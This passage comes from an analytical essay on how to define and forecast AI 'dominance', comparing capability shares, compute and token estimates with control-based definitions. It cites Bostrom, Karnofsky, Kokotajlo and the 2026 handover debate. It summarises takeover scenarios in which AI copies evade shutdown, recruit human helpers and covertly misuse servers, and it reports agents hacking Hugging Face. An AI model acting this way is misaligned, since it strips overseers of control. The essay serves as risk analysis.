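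Altman has since repeated the premise more often than the claim itself. In September 2026 he told the journalist Alex Heath that a year earlier he had not expected a short-term path to superintelligence, but "now I think it may happen".

### Musk's forecast

In April 2024, Musk said the total "sentient compute" of AI would probably exceed that of all humans in five years, meaning 2029 (Marcus, 2026, *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*). In June 2026, replying to the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis on X, he again said five years, which moved the date to 2031 (*Elon Musk Predicts AI Will Eclipse Human Intelligence in 5 Years*, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East).

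The phrase "sentient compute" conflates the two kinds of share, but Musk gave some reasoning in 2024, saying that AI hardware was growing at least tenfold a year and that software breakthroughs added to this growth. Epoch AI estimates that new capacity is growing only about 2.5-fold a year. Over five years, tenfold annual growth multiplies a quantity by 100,000, while 2.5-fold growth multiplies it by about 100.

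Musk came closest to a measure in another post that June. He wrote that harnessing a millionth of the Sun's power for AI would give "much more than a million times the intelligence of all of humanity" (Business Today, 2026). His claim can be used to estimate the power per human-equivalent. The Sun puts out about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, so a millionth is 3.8 × 10²⁰ watts. Dividing that by a million times 8.3 billion people gives about 46 kilowatts each. That is roughly 40 H100-equivalents, at the 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent that Epoch AI estimates for OpenAI's data centres.

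At 46 kilowatts per human equivalent, matching all 8.3 billion people would take over a hundred times as much electricity as the world generates. Musk said "much more than a million", so his figure for power per human equivalent must be lower than 46 kilowatts. He hasn't said what it is, but his five-year forecast works only if it is hundreds of times lower.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises AI companies' claims, objects that Musk keeps moving his dates back and that machines still fail at things smart people can usually do, such as not making things up. At the end of 2024 Marcus set ten challenges for AI, and by his count it has solved about none of them. His complaint about the dates is fair. His complaint about ability concerns *q* at particular tasks, whereas Musk forecast a total. Still, it means that anyone who multiplies a huge *N* by a single *q* needs to explain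 what that *q* averages.

### Parity in research effort

The philosopher MacAskill and his colleague Moorhouse, a researcher, give the most developed version of the argument, but apply it only to research. They define "AI research effort" as the research-relevant thinking that all running AI systems contribute, measured by the number of remote human researchers needed to contribute the same. AI reaches parity when its contribution is equivalent to doubling the number of human researchers. In the formula, parity is *N* × *q* = *H*, a capability share of 50%, with *H* at roughly ten million.

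Elsewhere, the paper describes parity as AI systems collectively being able to do almost all the research-relevant thinking that humans can. This condition is about performance, so AI could meet it without supplying half of the total, or supply half without meeting it.

They expect parity within two decades and think it could come well within one. Their main argument, though, is about how fast AI research effort grows, which they calculate by multiplying several trends.

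| What grows | Growth per year | Basis for the rate |
|---|---|---|
| Computing in the largest training runs | 4.5-fold | Epoch AI's estimates since 2010, with a 90% interval of 1.5 to 11.8 for 2022–2024 |
| Algorithmic efficiency in training | 3-fold | research on the computing needed to train a language model to a fixed performance |
| Effective training compute | over 10-fold | the two rates above, multiplied |
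| Efficiency of running a model of fixed ability | about 10-fold | MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that it keeps pace with effective training compute, and cite the fall in token prices |
| Computing available for inference | 2.5-fold | growth of 2.3-fold a year in Nvidia's installed chips, rounded up for chips this leaves out |
| AI research effort | at least 25-fold | 10 × 2.5 |

The step from training to running is the weakest. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite a study of a simple board game in which ten times more training cut the computing needed during play about fifteenfold. For language models, they reason in a footnote that halving the computing needed to run a model takes about four times the effective training compute. On that basis, a tenfold gain in training would give only about a 3.2-fold gain in running efficiency, and the total would grow about 8-fold a year rather than 25-fold.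 The fall in token prices fits the higher figure better, but prices also reflect cheaper hardware and profit margins. A high score on MMLU also doesn't show that a small model can do the same research as a larger one.

Their estimate for inference is consistent with growth in the year to mid-2026, which was 2.6-fold by peak speed and 4.6-fold by Li's index.

Other assumptions lower the estimate. It leaves out gains from better ways of using a model after its initial training. Anthropic informally estimated these gains at another threefold a year, which would raise the total to 75-fold. The estimate also assumes that developers use every gain to run more copies. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect developers to use some of the gains to make models smarter, and think this would often add more than doubling the number of copies would. They acknowledge that readers may reject one assumption, that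 research effort rises in line with the number of AI researchers.

They compare 25-fold annual growth in AI research effort with growth of roughly 4% a year in the number of human researchers, and call the first 600 times faster. That is the ratio of the percentages, 2,400% to 4%. Measured by doublings, the gap is smaller but still huge, at about 80-fold, because AI research effort would double every two and a half months and the number of human researchers about every eighteen years.

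Their argument also allows for a slowdown. In their conservative scenario for the decade after parity, research effort grows fivefold a year even though training runs stop growing and AI doesn't speed up its own development. They add that if current rates slowed by a factor of 100, total research effort would still grow far faster than it has so far. A hundredth of 2,400% is 24% a year, six times the human rate. They write that the growth would take AI "far beyond the collective thinking power of all humanity".

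### Why *q* has no agreed measure

Moravec's paper contains an example of how *q* changes with the task. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, processed chess moves as fast as a general-purpose machine running 3 × 10¹² instructions per second. That is about a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for a brain, and he suggested that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of about one thirtieth. A machine with the full power of one brain could therefore play like thirty Kasparovs at once. Moravec also put a person's ability at general calculation below one instruction per second, so the same machine's *q* would be more than 100 trillion for arithmetic, compared with 30 for chess and 1 for tasks that people do at full efficiency.

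Language models' abilities are uneven too. According to The Decoder's *Sam Altman says a whole generation of researchers held AI back*, Altman told a Stanford audience that the models had surpassed human intelligence in some areas but "seem much worse than people" at very long tasks that need a lot of judgement. An average over both kinds of task depends on how much weight each gets, and there are no agreed weights.

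Asking how many people would be needed to produce the same output doesn't settle the matter either. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the protein structures Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted in one year would have taken laboratories 80 years and 300 billion hours of research to determine by experiment. At 2,000 hours a year, this equals 150 million researcher-years, fifteen times the annual work of all the world's researchers. By this measure, AlphaFold alone would have passed parity with human researchers, which is absurd because nobody would have paid for 300 billion hours of that work. MacAskill and Moorhouse avoid this by defining parity by AI's contribution to research as a whole, but then somebody has to judge how much 200 million protein structures contribute.

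Multiplying *N* by *q* also assumes that ability adds up, so that a thousand workers with a *q* of 1,000 equal a million with a *q* of 1. In 1999 Kasparov won a game against "the world", in which four world-class players suggested moves and tens of thousands of people analysed them and voted. MacAskill and Moorhouse use the game to show how much a gain in ability can be worth, but it also shows that combining the votes of weaker players needn't produce a stronger player.

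Adding researchers has a similar problem, because they duplicate each other's work. MacAskill and Moorhouse use a conservative estimate in which 100 times as many researchers speed up research only about 30-fold.

The choice between many workers and a few very able ones may soon matter in practice. The Russian-language *Сэм Альтман рассказал, как OpenAI собирается автоматизировать строительство дата-центров* (2026) reports that Altman said on the podcast Cheeky Pint in October 2026 that teams of models slightly above human ability might be preferable to a single extremely intelligent system. He also said that one mathematical problem had taken about $10 million of computing. Developers can evidently get a better result by using far more computing on one problem, which raises *q* and lowers *N* on the same chips.

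### What a rough estimate can settle

Defenders of a capability share can reply that a threshold doesn't need an exact *q*, since AI's share passes 50% whenever *q* is greater than *H*/*N*. If the managers of the laboratory with 100 researchers and 400 copies know only that *q* lies between 0.1 and 0.5, AI's share is between 29% and 67%, and they can't tell whether it has passed half. With 4,000 copies, the same range of *q* gives a share of 80% to 95%, so they can tell that it has.

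Fast growth also makes the date of parity less sensitive to errors in *q*, the measure of how good AI workers are. If AI research effort grows 25-fold a year, a tenfold error in *q* moves that date by less than nine months. At fivefold growth, the same error moves it by about seventeen months.

Moravec's record is somewhat encouraging on this point. His estimate of the brain's computing power rose from 10¹² operations per second in the 1970s to 10¹³ in the mid-1980s and 10¹⁴ in the 1990s. In the mid-1980s he expected a $10,000 machine to reach his estimate by 2020 or 2030. After raising the estimate, he expected a $1,000 machine to reach it by about 2030. The date held partly by luck, because the cost of computing had started to fall faster.

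The reply works when someone has overestimated or underestimated the quality of AI workers by some factor. It is much weaker when AI can't do a task at all. In that case *q* is zero, *H*/*N* never falls to zero however many copies run, and faster growth doesn't bring the date closer. MacAskill and Moorhouse answer that research as a whole could advance a century in a decade with no progress in medicine, if mathematics and computer science moved fast enough. Their answer relies on an average across fields, and it commits them to a threshold that AI could pass while people still did all the medical research.

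## The case that dominance means control, not a share

Neither AI's share of computing power nor its share of human-equivalent intelligence measures who decides how either is used. A company's shareholders do almost none of its work, but they can replace the managers or sell the business, so nobody would say the staff are dominant just because they do most of the thinking. Similarly, a small army can rule a country in which everyone else grows the food and runs the hospitals.

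If dominance means control, AI could do most of the world's thinking without being dominant, as long as people could still change its instructions or switch it off. It could also become dominant while doing very little of the thinking, if nobody could stop it.

### Two hypothetical cases

Suppose a billion people do cognitive work. In the 90% case, AI does the work of nine billion more people. Governments, companies and individuals set its tasks and can shut down any system, even one that resists. In the 5% case, AI does the work of only 53 million people, but its systems run on servers that nobody can find or switch off. They also have enough control over weapons and power grids that no government can safely act against them.

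| Threshold, with a cut-off of 50% | The 90% case: people can stop AI | The 5% case: nobody can stop AI |
|---|---|---|
| Capability share | passed | not passed |
| AI's share of all computing | almost certainly passed | depends on how many chips the work takes |
| Self-directed share of AI chips | not passed if people choose the jobs | passed only if the unstoppable systems use most of the chips |
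| Control | not passed | passed |

No cut-off for the capability share can count AI as dominant in the 5% case but not in the 90% case, because any cut-off low enough for AI to pass in the first is also low enough for it to pass in the second. AI's share of all computing is no better as a measure of control. By the rough estimate of 62%, it was already above half at the end of 2025, yet developers could still switch off their models.

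The 90% case may be hard to sustain. If AI does nine hours of work for every hour that people do, even people who did nothing but check it would have less than seven minutes for each hour of AI work. In practice they would use other AI systems for most of the checking. The power to switch a system off is of little use to people who never learn that something is wrong. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, whose biggest fear is that within five to twenty years "all humans will just have no idea what is happening anymore".

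The 5% case has a partial precedent. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers and conquered an empire of several million people within about two years. But tens of thousands of local allies fought beside him, and smallpox killed many of the defenders. A small minority can take over, though it may need help from part of the majority.

### When control passes to AI

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known definition in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). An AI has a "decisive strategic advantage" when its technology and other advantages are enough for it to achieve "complete world domination". It becomes dominant when it acquires this advantage, even if it never uses it. Similarly, a chess player can have a forced win several moves before checkmate without either player noticing.

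How large the advantage must be depends on the opposition. According to EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage*, a technology that would have been enough to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Dominating the world may also be much harder than destroying it, because the AI might have to be safe from every present and future attack. Bostrom's definition therefore excludes an AI that destroys civilisation and itself in the same attack. The definition also concerns a single agent, so if thousands of rival AI systems ran the world, perhaps none of them would have a decisive strategic advantage, even though people would have lost control.

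Holden Karnofsky, then co-leader of the funder Open Philanthropy, considered AI systems as a group in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022). By "defeat" he means killing, enslaving or forcibly containing everybody, not subtler harms such as manipulation.

Karnofsky argues that AI wouldn't have to be smarter than people to take control. His example, which uses estimates by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, starts in about 2036 with the first AI system that can do any job a person could do remotely. Training the system takes far more computing than running it, so the developer could reuse the computing power from training to run several hundred million copies for a year, equal to 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. If each copy did one person's work, AI's capability share would be about 5% to 9%.

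He calls this a starting point. He expects the copies to earn money for more hardware and to find ways to run on less of it, which could raise their number to billions. He also thinks people would struggle to switch them off. The copies could recruit human allies to rent servers for them, or appear to be working normally while using a company's servers for their own ends.

Karnofsky considers AI dominant once its systems could win a fight against everyone else. But he assumes for the sake of argument that the systems would coordinate against people, and leaves whether they would for later posts. Without coordination, hundreds of millions of copies working for rival companies and governments aren't a single force, any more than the world's soldiers are.

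Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the AI 2027 project, puts the decisive moment earlier. In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), he objected to using economic growth to date the arrival of powerful AI. One popular measure, from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, was whether world output would double over four years before it first doubled in a single year. Kokotajlo thought forecasters should instead date the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI.

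The point of no return might come when a developer deploys a dangerous system, when it finishes training one, or years before either. Kokotajlo expected it to be a period rather than a single day. People might lose the ability to change the outcome before AI controls anything, just as a boat can drift too far to row back long before it reaches a waterfall. In a later review, Kokotajlo stood by his argument that the point of no return would probably come before economic growth accelerated.

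The difference between losing influence and losing a fight affects current forecasts. In November 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #194*, an issue of the newsletter thezvi, that Christiano saw a "material risk of AI takeover in the next 6-12 months". Mowshowitz himself saw a substantial risk of passing the point of no return in 2027. These are forecasts of different events, because people could pass the point of no return in 2027 and see no takeover until years later. Mowshowitz added that the terms needed better definitions.

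*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes a loss of human control without a takeover. Governments, companies and cultural institutions serve people partly because they need people as taxpayers, soldiers, workers and customers. If AI fills those roles, institutions can do without people, and people's votes and purchases have less effect. Changes in one area also speed up changes in others. For example, a government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to protect people's wages.

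Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, describes the commercial part of this process in OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, an essay that gives his own views and not the company's. He imagines a company whose AI systems do research, negotiate contracts, allocate capital and build products better than people can, even with AI's help. If human involvement only slows the company down, its managers and owners have a strong incentive to withdraw. Once this happens at companies everywhere, people no longer run the economy, even though no AI system has disobeyed an instruction.

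The nearest thing to a moment of dominance in this gradual change is the point after which people could not regain their influence even if they agreed to try. Shares matter more in this account than in Bostrom's or Kokotajlo's, because people lose influence by no longer being needed. On this argument the 90% case is unlikely to last, since people who do only a tenth of the work have little to bargain with.

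### How forecasters tried to define control

Forecasters have trouble wording questions about control. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an eight-week exercise that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2023 with 11 people who were worried that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 who were sceptical. Most of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction.

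The groups nearly agreed about capability. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But they disagreed widely about when AI would displace humans as the primary force determining what happens in the future. The median answer was 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics.

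Some sceptics thought AI would also need strong physical abilities to do severe harm, and a long tail of tasks would still require people. Rosenberg and colleagues say they need more research to explain why the sceptics expected such a long gap between powerful AI and AI in charge. The groups were small, and the organisers chose them because they disagreed, so the two dates are poor evidence of what experts in general believe. The wording may also explain some of the gap, because "primary force" has no stated test.

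The institute also had doubts about its definition of "AI takeover", which it thought might not match people's intuitions about which futures are good or bad. It discussed the problem on the Effective Altruism Forum with a commenter named Ryan, probably Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research.

The institute said it first wanted to define existential catastrophe much as the philosopher Toby Ord does, including the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. It couldn't write satisfying rules for judging whether that had happened, or whether the world had become an unrecoverable dystopia, so it settled for extinction and unrecoverable collapse. For future questions, it thought the key was to define "AI control of resources and power" carefully.

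Ryan had proposed testing for this by asking whether, if "the AIs in control wanted to kill or torture humans", "they could easily do ...". He agreed that control of resources and power was the key, but also required that either nobody had intended the AIs to be humanity's successors, or somebody had but the AIs were "importantly misaligned", and the group that appointed them would think in hindsight that better-aligned AIs, or keeping control, would have been much better. He called it "unfortunate" that the definition "has to be so complex". The institute said it might consult him when writing detailed criteria.

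By Ryan's test, AI isn't in control in the 90% case, because people can shut down even a system that resists, so it couldn't easily kill them. If people could shut AI down only because it obeyed, it could easily kill them if it wanted to, so it would already be in control. The two situations would look the same from outside as long as AI obeyed.

His condition about intentions separates takeover from dominance. If people willingly appointed AI as their successor and never regretted it, no takeover would have happened, but AI would still control the future.

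### The 2026 debate over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026 the heads of the largest AI companies argued in public about whether people should ever hand over decisions to AI. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported that some Anthropic employees expected people to hand authority to superintelligent systems, and thought that in many cases they should. Supporters argue that once AI prevents disasters better than any person, refusing to let it decide becomes irrational, just as people should drive much less once self-driving cars are clearly safer. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

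Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote on X the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He compared government by AI with autocracy, whose defenders have claimed since ancient times that it makes faster and better decisions. He wrote that even if they were right, people should never give up self-determination for efficiency. Nash's *Anthropic CEO Denies Calling For World to ‘Surrender Human Free Will’* quotes him as saying that this argument "applies word for word against governance by AI". Amodei distinguished governing from particular tasks, such as driving cars, designing drugs and writing software, which he said are clearly desirable to automate in many cases. By his distinction, the 90% case would count as automation, not a handover.

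The distinction is less clear for decisions that fall between routine tasks and governing. In February, as Mills recalled, Amodei had told The New York Times that people would want AI to take over decisions on which lives and safety depend. He had also argued that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons for their defence if adversaries deployed them first. Each decision to fire is a single task, but a country that depended on such weapons couldn't easily return those decisions to people. Amodei has also said that in many cases people will want to stay in charge even if they decide worse than AI would.

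Anthropic is a small version of the 90% case. Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to the company's codebase in September, according to its filing for a stock-market listing, as reported in The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*. Writing code is only part of an engineer's job, and people still decide what to build. Amodei wrote that the company doesn't expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models fully autonomously, but he didn't say where the limit should be.

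OpenAI published its position on 30 November in *People must remain in control of the future*. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They argued that people could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. OpenAI also wrote that it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrendered control.

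OpenAI suggests basing the thresholds mainly on perplexity, together with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text, and lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 4 is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among four equally likely ones.

OpenAI's proposal would limit how capable each model can be, but not how much thinking AI does in total. A model's perplexity is the same whether a company runs one copy or a billion, so Karnofsky's several hundred million copies could all run without exceeding the limit. The proposal better addresses the fear that a few extremely capable systems might escape human understanding. Somebody would still have to choose the limit, and Altman wrote that society would have to decide how much smarter than people it is comfortable letting AI become.

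Competition could make any such limit hard to keep. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports Altman's view that preventing a gradual handover requires accounting for competitive pressure and for both accidental and deliberate transfers of control. Mowshowitz also opposes a handover, but wrote in thezvi that "'Handover is not the plan' is not a plan". He expects strong forces to push people to give up control once superintelligence exists, and thinks every known alternative looks worse, which he sees as a reason not to build it.

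Other critics asked which people would keep control. Lovely's (2026) *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* argued that nobody had voted for companies to build machines that replace people, and that people wouldn't vote for it if given the chance. The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI* objected that Ball's remedies, which include restricting information about AI to a trusted few, could produce a monopoly. People would then control AI, but most would have no more say than if AI controlled itself. A definition of dominance as control therefore has to specify which people it refers to, just as a capability share has to specify its comparison group.

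Teslo (2026) describes, in *Handing over humanity*, a conversation with an employee of a large AI lab who saw no alternative to permanent rule by a hopefully benevolent AI once superintelligence exists. The employee didn't want this outcome but preferred it to human extinction. An AI that ruled this way would be dominant by any definition based on control, even if the people who gave it power were content with the result.

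### A share as a warning sign

The main reply from people who define dominance as a share is that nobody can observe control in advance. An AI that had a decisive strategic advantage and didn't use it could look the same as one that had none. Karnofsky expects some warning signs, but he compares a takeover to a civil war, in which people quickly start fighting once they see a chance of success. If people could recognise AI's dominance only after they had lost the power to respond, defining dominance as control would be no use as a warning.

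This reply is too strong, because people can test some parts of control. In the Forecasting Research Institute's exercise, one of the most informative short-term questions was whether METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. The sceptics said that demonstrations of dangerous abilities would change their minds more than theoretical arguments would.

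Real incidents also provide evidence. In the summer of 2026, autonomous agents developed by OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI could still pause training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, so the incident was a failure to control some agents, not a general loss of control. But tests and incidents provide evidence only about systems that people examine or catch.

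A share is meant to include every AI system, and even Karnofsky writes that "What matters is the total number and resources of AIs vs. humans." Smith (2026), in *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth*, also treats ability as a sign of lost control. He compares living with AI more intelligent than any human to sleeping next to a tiger, which is dangerous whether or not it bites. But his argument depends on how intelligent AI is, so it supports a threshold based on performance more than one based on a share.

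A share can serve as a warning only if its cut-off is well below the level at which people might lose control. If a capability share of 5% could be dangerous, a 50% cut-off is too late. Going from 5% to 50% means a 19-fold rise in the ratio of AI to human thinking. That would take about 11 months at the 25-fold annual growth that MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate, and about 22 months at fivefold growth. A 1% cut-off would come about six months before AI reached 5% at the faster rate, and about a year before at the slower one, giving people that long to find out whether they could still switch AI off.

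## How much computing equals one human worker

To compare chips with people, forecasters need a conversion rate. They have estimated it from the brain's computing power, from the number of tokens a person thinks in a day, and from the number of AI agents that fit in the memory of the world's chips. These estimates range from less than one to about 165 workers per H100-equivalent.

### Counting brains

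In 2020 Joe Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, published a long report on how much computing would match the human brain. His main method counts signals between nerve cells. The brain has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the junctions where one cell signals to another, and an average cell fires between once every ten seconds and once a second. So 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses every second. Carlsmith estimated that a computer would need between 1 and 100 FLOP to reproduce the effect of each signal, which gives

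10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals per second × 1 to 100 FLOP per signal = 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

In a 2020 report, Joe Carlsmith judged that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s was more likely than not enough to do tasks as well as a human brain does, given the right software, which he warned might be very hard to create. Hans Moravec's estimate of 10¹⁴, extrapolated from the retina, falls inside the range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s that Carlsmith derived from the brain's mechanisms.

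An H100 performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at peak. That equals two human brains at Carlsmith's central estimate of the brain's computing power, 200 at the low end of his range and one-fiftieth of a brain at the high end. The roughly 31 million H100-equivalents sold by mid-2026 would therefore equal 62 million brains, with a range from 620,000 to 6.2 billion, about three-quarters of the world's population.

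Better brain science might not narrow this range much, because part of the disagreement is about what counts as an operation. Sharma (2026) explains in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* that the low estimates come from counting only the signals that cross synapses. Adding the processing in a nerve cell's branches before it fires, and then the slower chemical signals, raises the total by orders of magnitude.

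Sharma's title refers to the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev, who ranked civilisations by the energy they use. Sharma asks how much machine thinking a given amount of energy could support, and he estimates the world's total for 2024 from electricity rather than chip sales:

1. Data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours that year, an average of 47 gigawatts.
2. He divides by 1.3 to remove cooling and other overheads.
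3. He assumes that between 5% and 30% of the rest ran AI.
4. He assumes that AI hardware achieves 10¹² FLOP per joule in practice, well below the peak that manufacturers advertise.

The result is 1.8 × 10²¹ to 1.1 × 10²² FLOP/s. This equals 180,000 to 1.1 million brains at Sharma's figure of 10¹⁶ FLOP/s per brain, which is ten times Carlsmith's central figure.

Sharma's midpoint is about a million brain-equivalents, but that is close to the maximum if the brain's computing power is set at his own central value. A million is the midpoint only of his wider range, 10⁵ to 10⁷, which also allows for uncertainty about the brain. That range should start lower, because his inputs allow as few as 18,000 brain-equivalents. He also writes that the Earth already supplies "tens of millions", which matches a different calculation in the paper that assumes computing uses 1% of the world's energy. Data centres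 of all kinds used about 0.24%. With Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain, Sharma's 2024 estimate becomes 1.8 to 11 million brain-equivalents.

By Sharma's figures, an artificial brain-equivalent needs about 10 kilowatts, while a human brain runs on about 20 watts. The world's entire energy supply would support about 2 billion brain-equivalents, a quarter of the human population. If each brain-equivalent needed only 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the same supply would support 20 billion. So whether today's energy supply could support as many brain-equivalents as there are people depends on the computing needed per brain, which researchers can't determine to within a factor of ten.

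A more basic problem with applying the brain method to current AI is that it estimates how much computing would be enough for everything a brain does, including seeing, moving and keeping the body running. A language model that drafts a contract does none of those things, so it may need far less.

### Counting tokens

A different approach compares models' output with human thinking. In October 2025 Epoch AI used it to estimate how many "digital workers" OpenAI could deploy on tasks its models could already do.

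Epoch AI first estimated how many tokens OpenAI's model GPT-5 could generate in a day. OpenAI had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents at the time and used about 44% of them, or 480,000, to run models for its users. At peak speed these chips would perform about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP a day. Epoch AI assumed they achieved between 5% and 30% of their peak, so it used a figure of about 10²⁵ FLOP a day. It estimated that GPT-5 uses between 50 billion and 300 billion parameters for each token, at 2 FLOP per parameter, or 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token. On these estimates, the chips could generate between 10 and 100 trillion tokens a day.

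Epoch AI also estimated OpenAI's daily token count from usage. ChatGPT was sending about 4 billion messages a day, which at 4,000 tokens each came to 16 trillion tokens. Software built on OpenAI's models added perhaps a quarter as many, bringing the total to 20 trillion. Combining the two estimates gave a median of 19 trillion. Epoch AI thought this was plausible because Google reportedly processed 980 trillion tokens in a month, or more than 30 trillion a day. That is a weak check, because Google's count may include the text its models read as well as the text they write.

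People don't produce tokens, so Epoch AI used an estimate that people think at about 380 words a minute. Over an eight-hour day, this comes to about 182,000 words, or 240,000 tokens. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by 240,000 gives about 80 million workers.

This estimate assumes that one GPT-5 token is worth one token of human thought. Epoch AI doubted that, so it made a second estimate using METR's tests, which measure how long software tasks take people and whether AI can do them. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour. An eight-hour day of such tasks would take 800,000 to 8 million tokens, so 19 trillion tokens would equal a day's work by 2.4 million to 24 million people.

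Epoch AI combined the two estimates and got a median of 7 million digital workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million, a roughly 750-fold range.

### The brain and token estimates compared

Epoch AI compared its result with the brain method. A brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s performs 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in a day, so OpenAI's 10²⁵ FLOP equalled about 116,000 brains. Epoch AI wrote that this was around 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but 7 million divided by 116,000 is about 60. The 80 million figure doesn't give 500 either, since it is nearly 700 times the brain count.

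Even a ratio of 60 overstates the disagreement, because the two methods use different working days. The 116,000 brains run around the clock, while each digital worker puts in eight hours a day. The brains therefore do the work of about 350,000 workers, and the ratio falls to 20.

The estimates are then compatible. If 10²⁵ FLOP a day does the work of 7 million people working eight hours each, one person's work takes about 5 × 10¹³ FLOP/s while they are working. This is a twentieth of Carlsmith's central figure but within his range. The estimate of 80 million workers implies about 4 × 10¹² FLOP/s, which is below the range. This lower figure could be right if thinking in words uses only part of the brain, but we would also expect it if a GPT-5 token were worth less than a token of human thought.

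The token method also depends on which human activity is counted as a day's thinking. Tom Davidson, who wrote about AI progress as a researcher for Open Philanthropy, assumed 10 words a second, a deliberately high figure for a person's thinking, speaking and writing combined. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, assumed an inner monologue of 100 tokens a minute in his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024). The table shows how many people GPT-5's estimated 19 trillion daily tokens would equal under these and other assumptions.

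| What stands for one person's day | Tokens per person per day | People equal to 19 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| All speech and writing, as Thompson counts them | 21,000 | 890 million |
| Eight hours of typing at 52 words a minute | 33,000 | 570 million |
| Eight hours of inner monologue (Aschenbrenner) | 48,000 | 400 million |
| Eight hours of reading at 238 words a minute | 152,000 | 125 million |
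| Eight hours of thinking (Epoch AI) | 240,000 | 80 million |
| Eight hours at 10 words a second (Davidson) | 384,000 | 50 million |
| Eight hours of METR's software tasks, done by GPT-5 | 800,000 to 8 million | 2.4 to 24 million |

The last row measures how many tokens an AI needs to complete a piece of work, while the other rows measure how fast people talk, type, read or think. Going by this row and Epoch AI's figure for human thinking speed, GPT-5 used between 3 and 33 times as many tokens as a person would think while doing the same software task. But Epoch AI notes that GPT-5 translates text with far fewer tokens than a human translator would need by the thinking-speed measure.

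### What a token is worth

AI agents have made tokens an even less reliable unit since 2025. *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. In August 2026, agents used 7.3 trillion tokens there, by a seven-day average, compared with 1.4 trillion for people. But more than 85% of the agents' tokens were cached text that the model had already processed.

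Excluding rereading, agents used at most about 1.1 trillion tokens, fewer than the 1.4 trillion credited to people. The comparison isn't exact, because people's tokens probably include some rereading too. OpenRouter also guesses whether a customer is a person or an agent from signals such as the time between requests, and puts unclear cases in a third category. Still, a threshold based on all tokens processed could count AI's contribution about seven times over just because agents reread their long records.

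Counting only the tokens that models write would avoid this, but it would still treat a correct proof and a page of abandoned reasoning as equal if they were the same length. The computing needed per token would also still vary with the length of the prompt. Epoch AI calculated the output of the world's Blackwell chips running the same model with short and long prompts. At human thinking speed and eight hours a day, that output equals about 7 billion workers with short prompts and 180 million with long ones.

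### Counting agents

In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) counted agents instead of tokens. They define an agent as one continuously running session of a model like those behind the coding tools Claude Code (Anthropic) and Codex (OpenAI).

Li and Bye started from high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of fast memory next to the processor in an AI chip. A shortage of this memory limits how many AI chips manufacturers can produce, so the number of chips can be predicted from forecasts of memory shipments. Li and Bye calculated how many Nvidia GB300 chips, or chips of equal capacity, the shipments projected for 2025 to 2027 would supply. They then multiplied the result by the number of agents one GB300 can run at once.

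Memory also limits the number of agents per chip. When Kimi K2.6 is spread over a rack of 72 GB300 chips, its parameters take up about 7 of each chip's 288 gigabytes. The rest can hold about 31 agents with caches of 9 gigabytes each. If each agent's record were a tenth as long, its cache would be a tenth the size and about 300 agents would fit, but the chip's speed would then probably limit the number first.

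In Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, Li and Bye estimate that the memory shipped through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million agents at once if every agent used a frontier model, the most capable available. An agent running nonstop works 168 hours a week, 4.2 times the roughly 40 hours of a full-time employee, so the agents would work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time workers.

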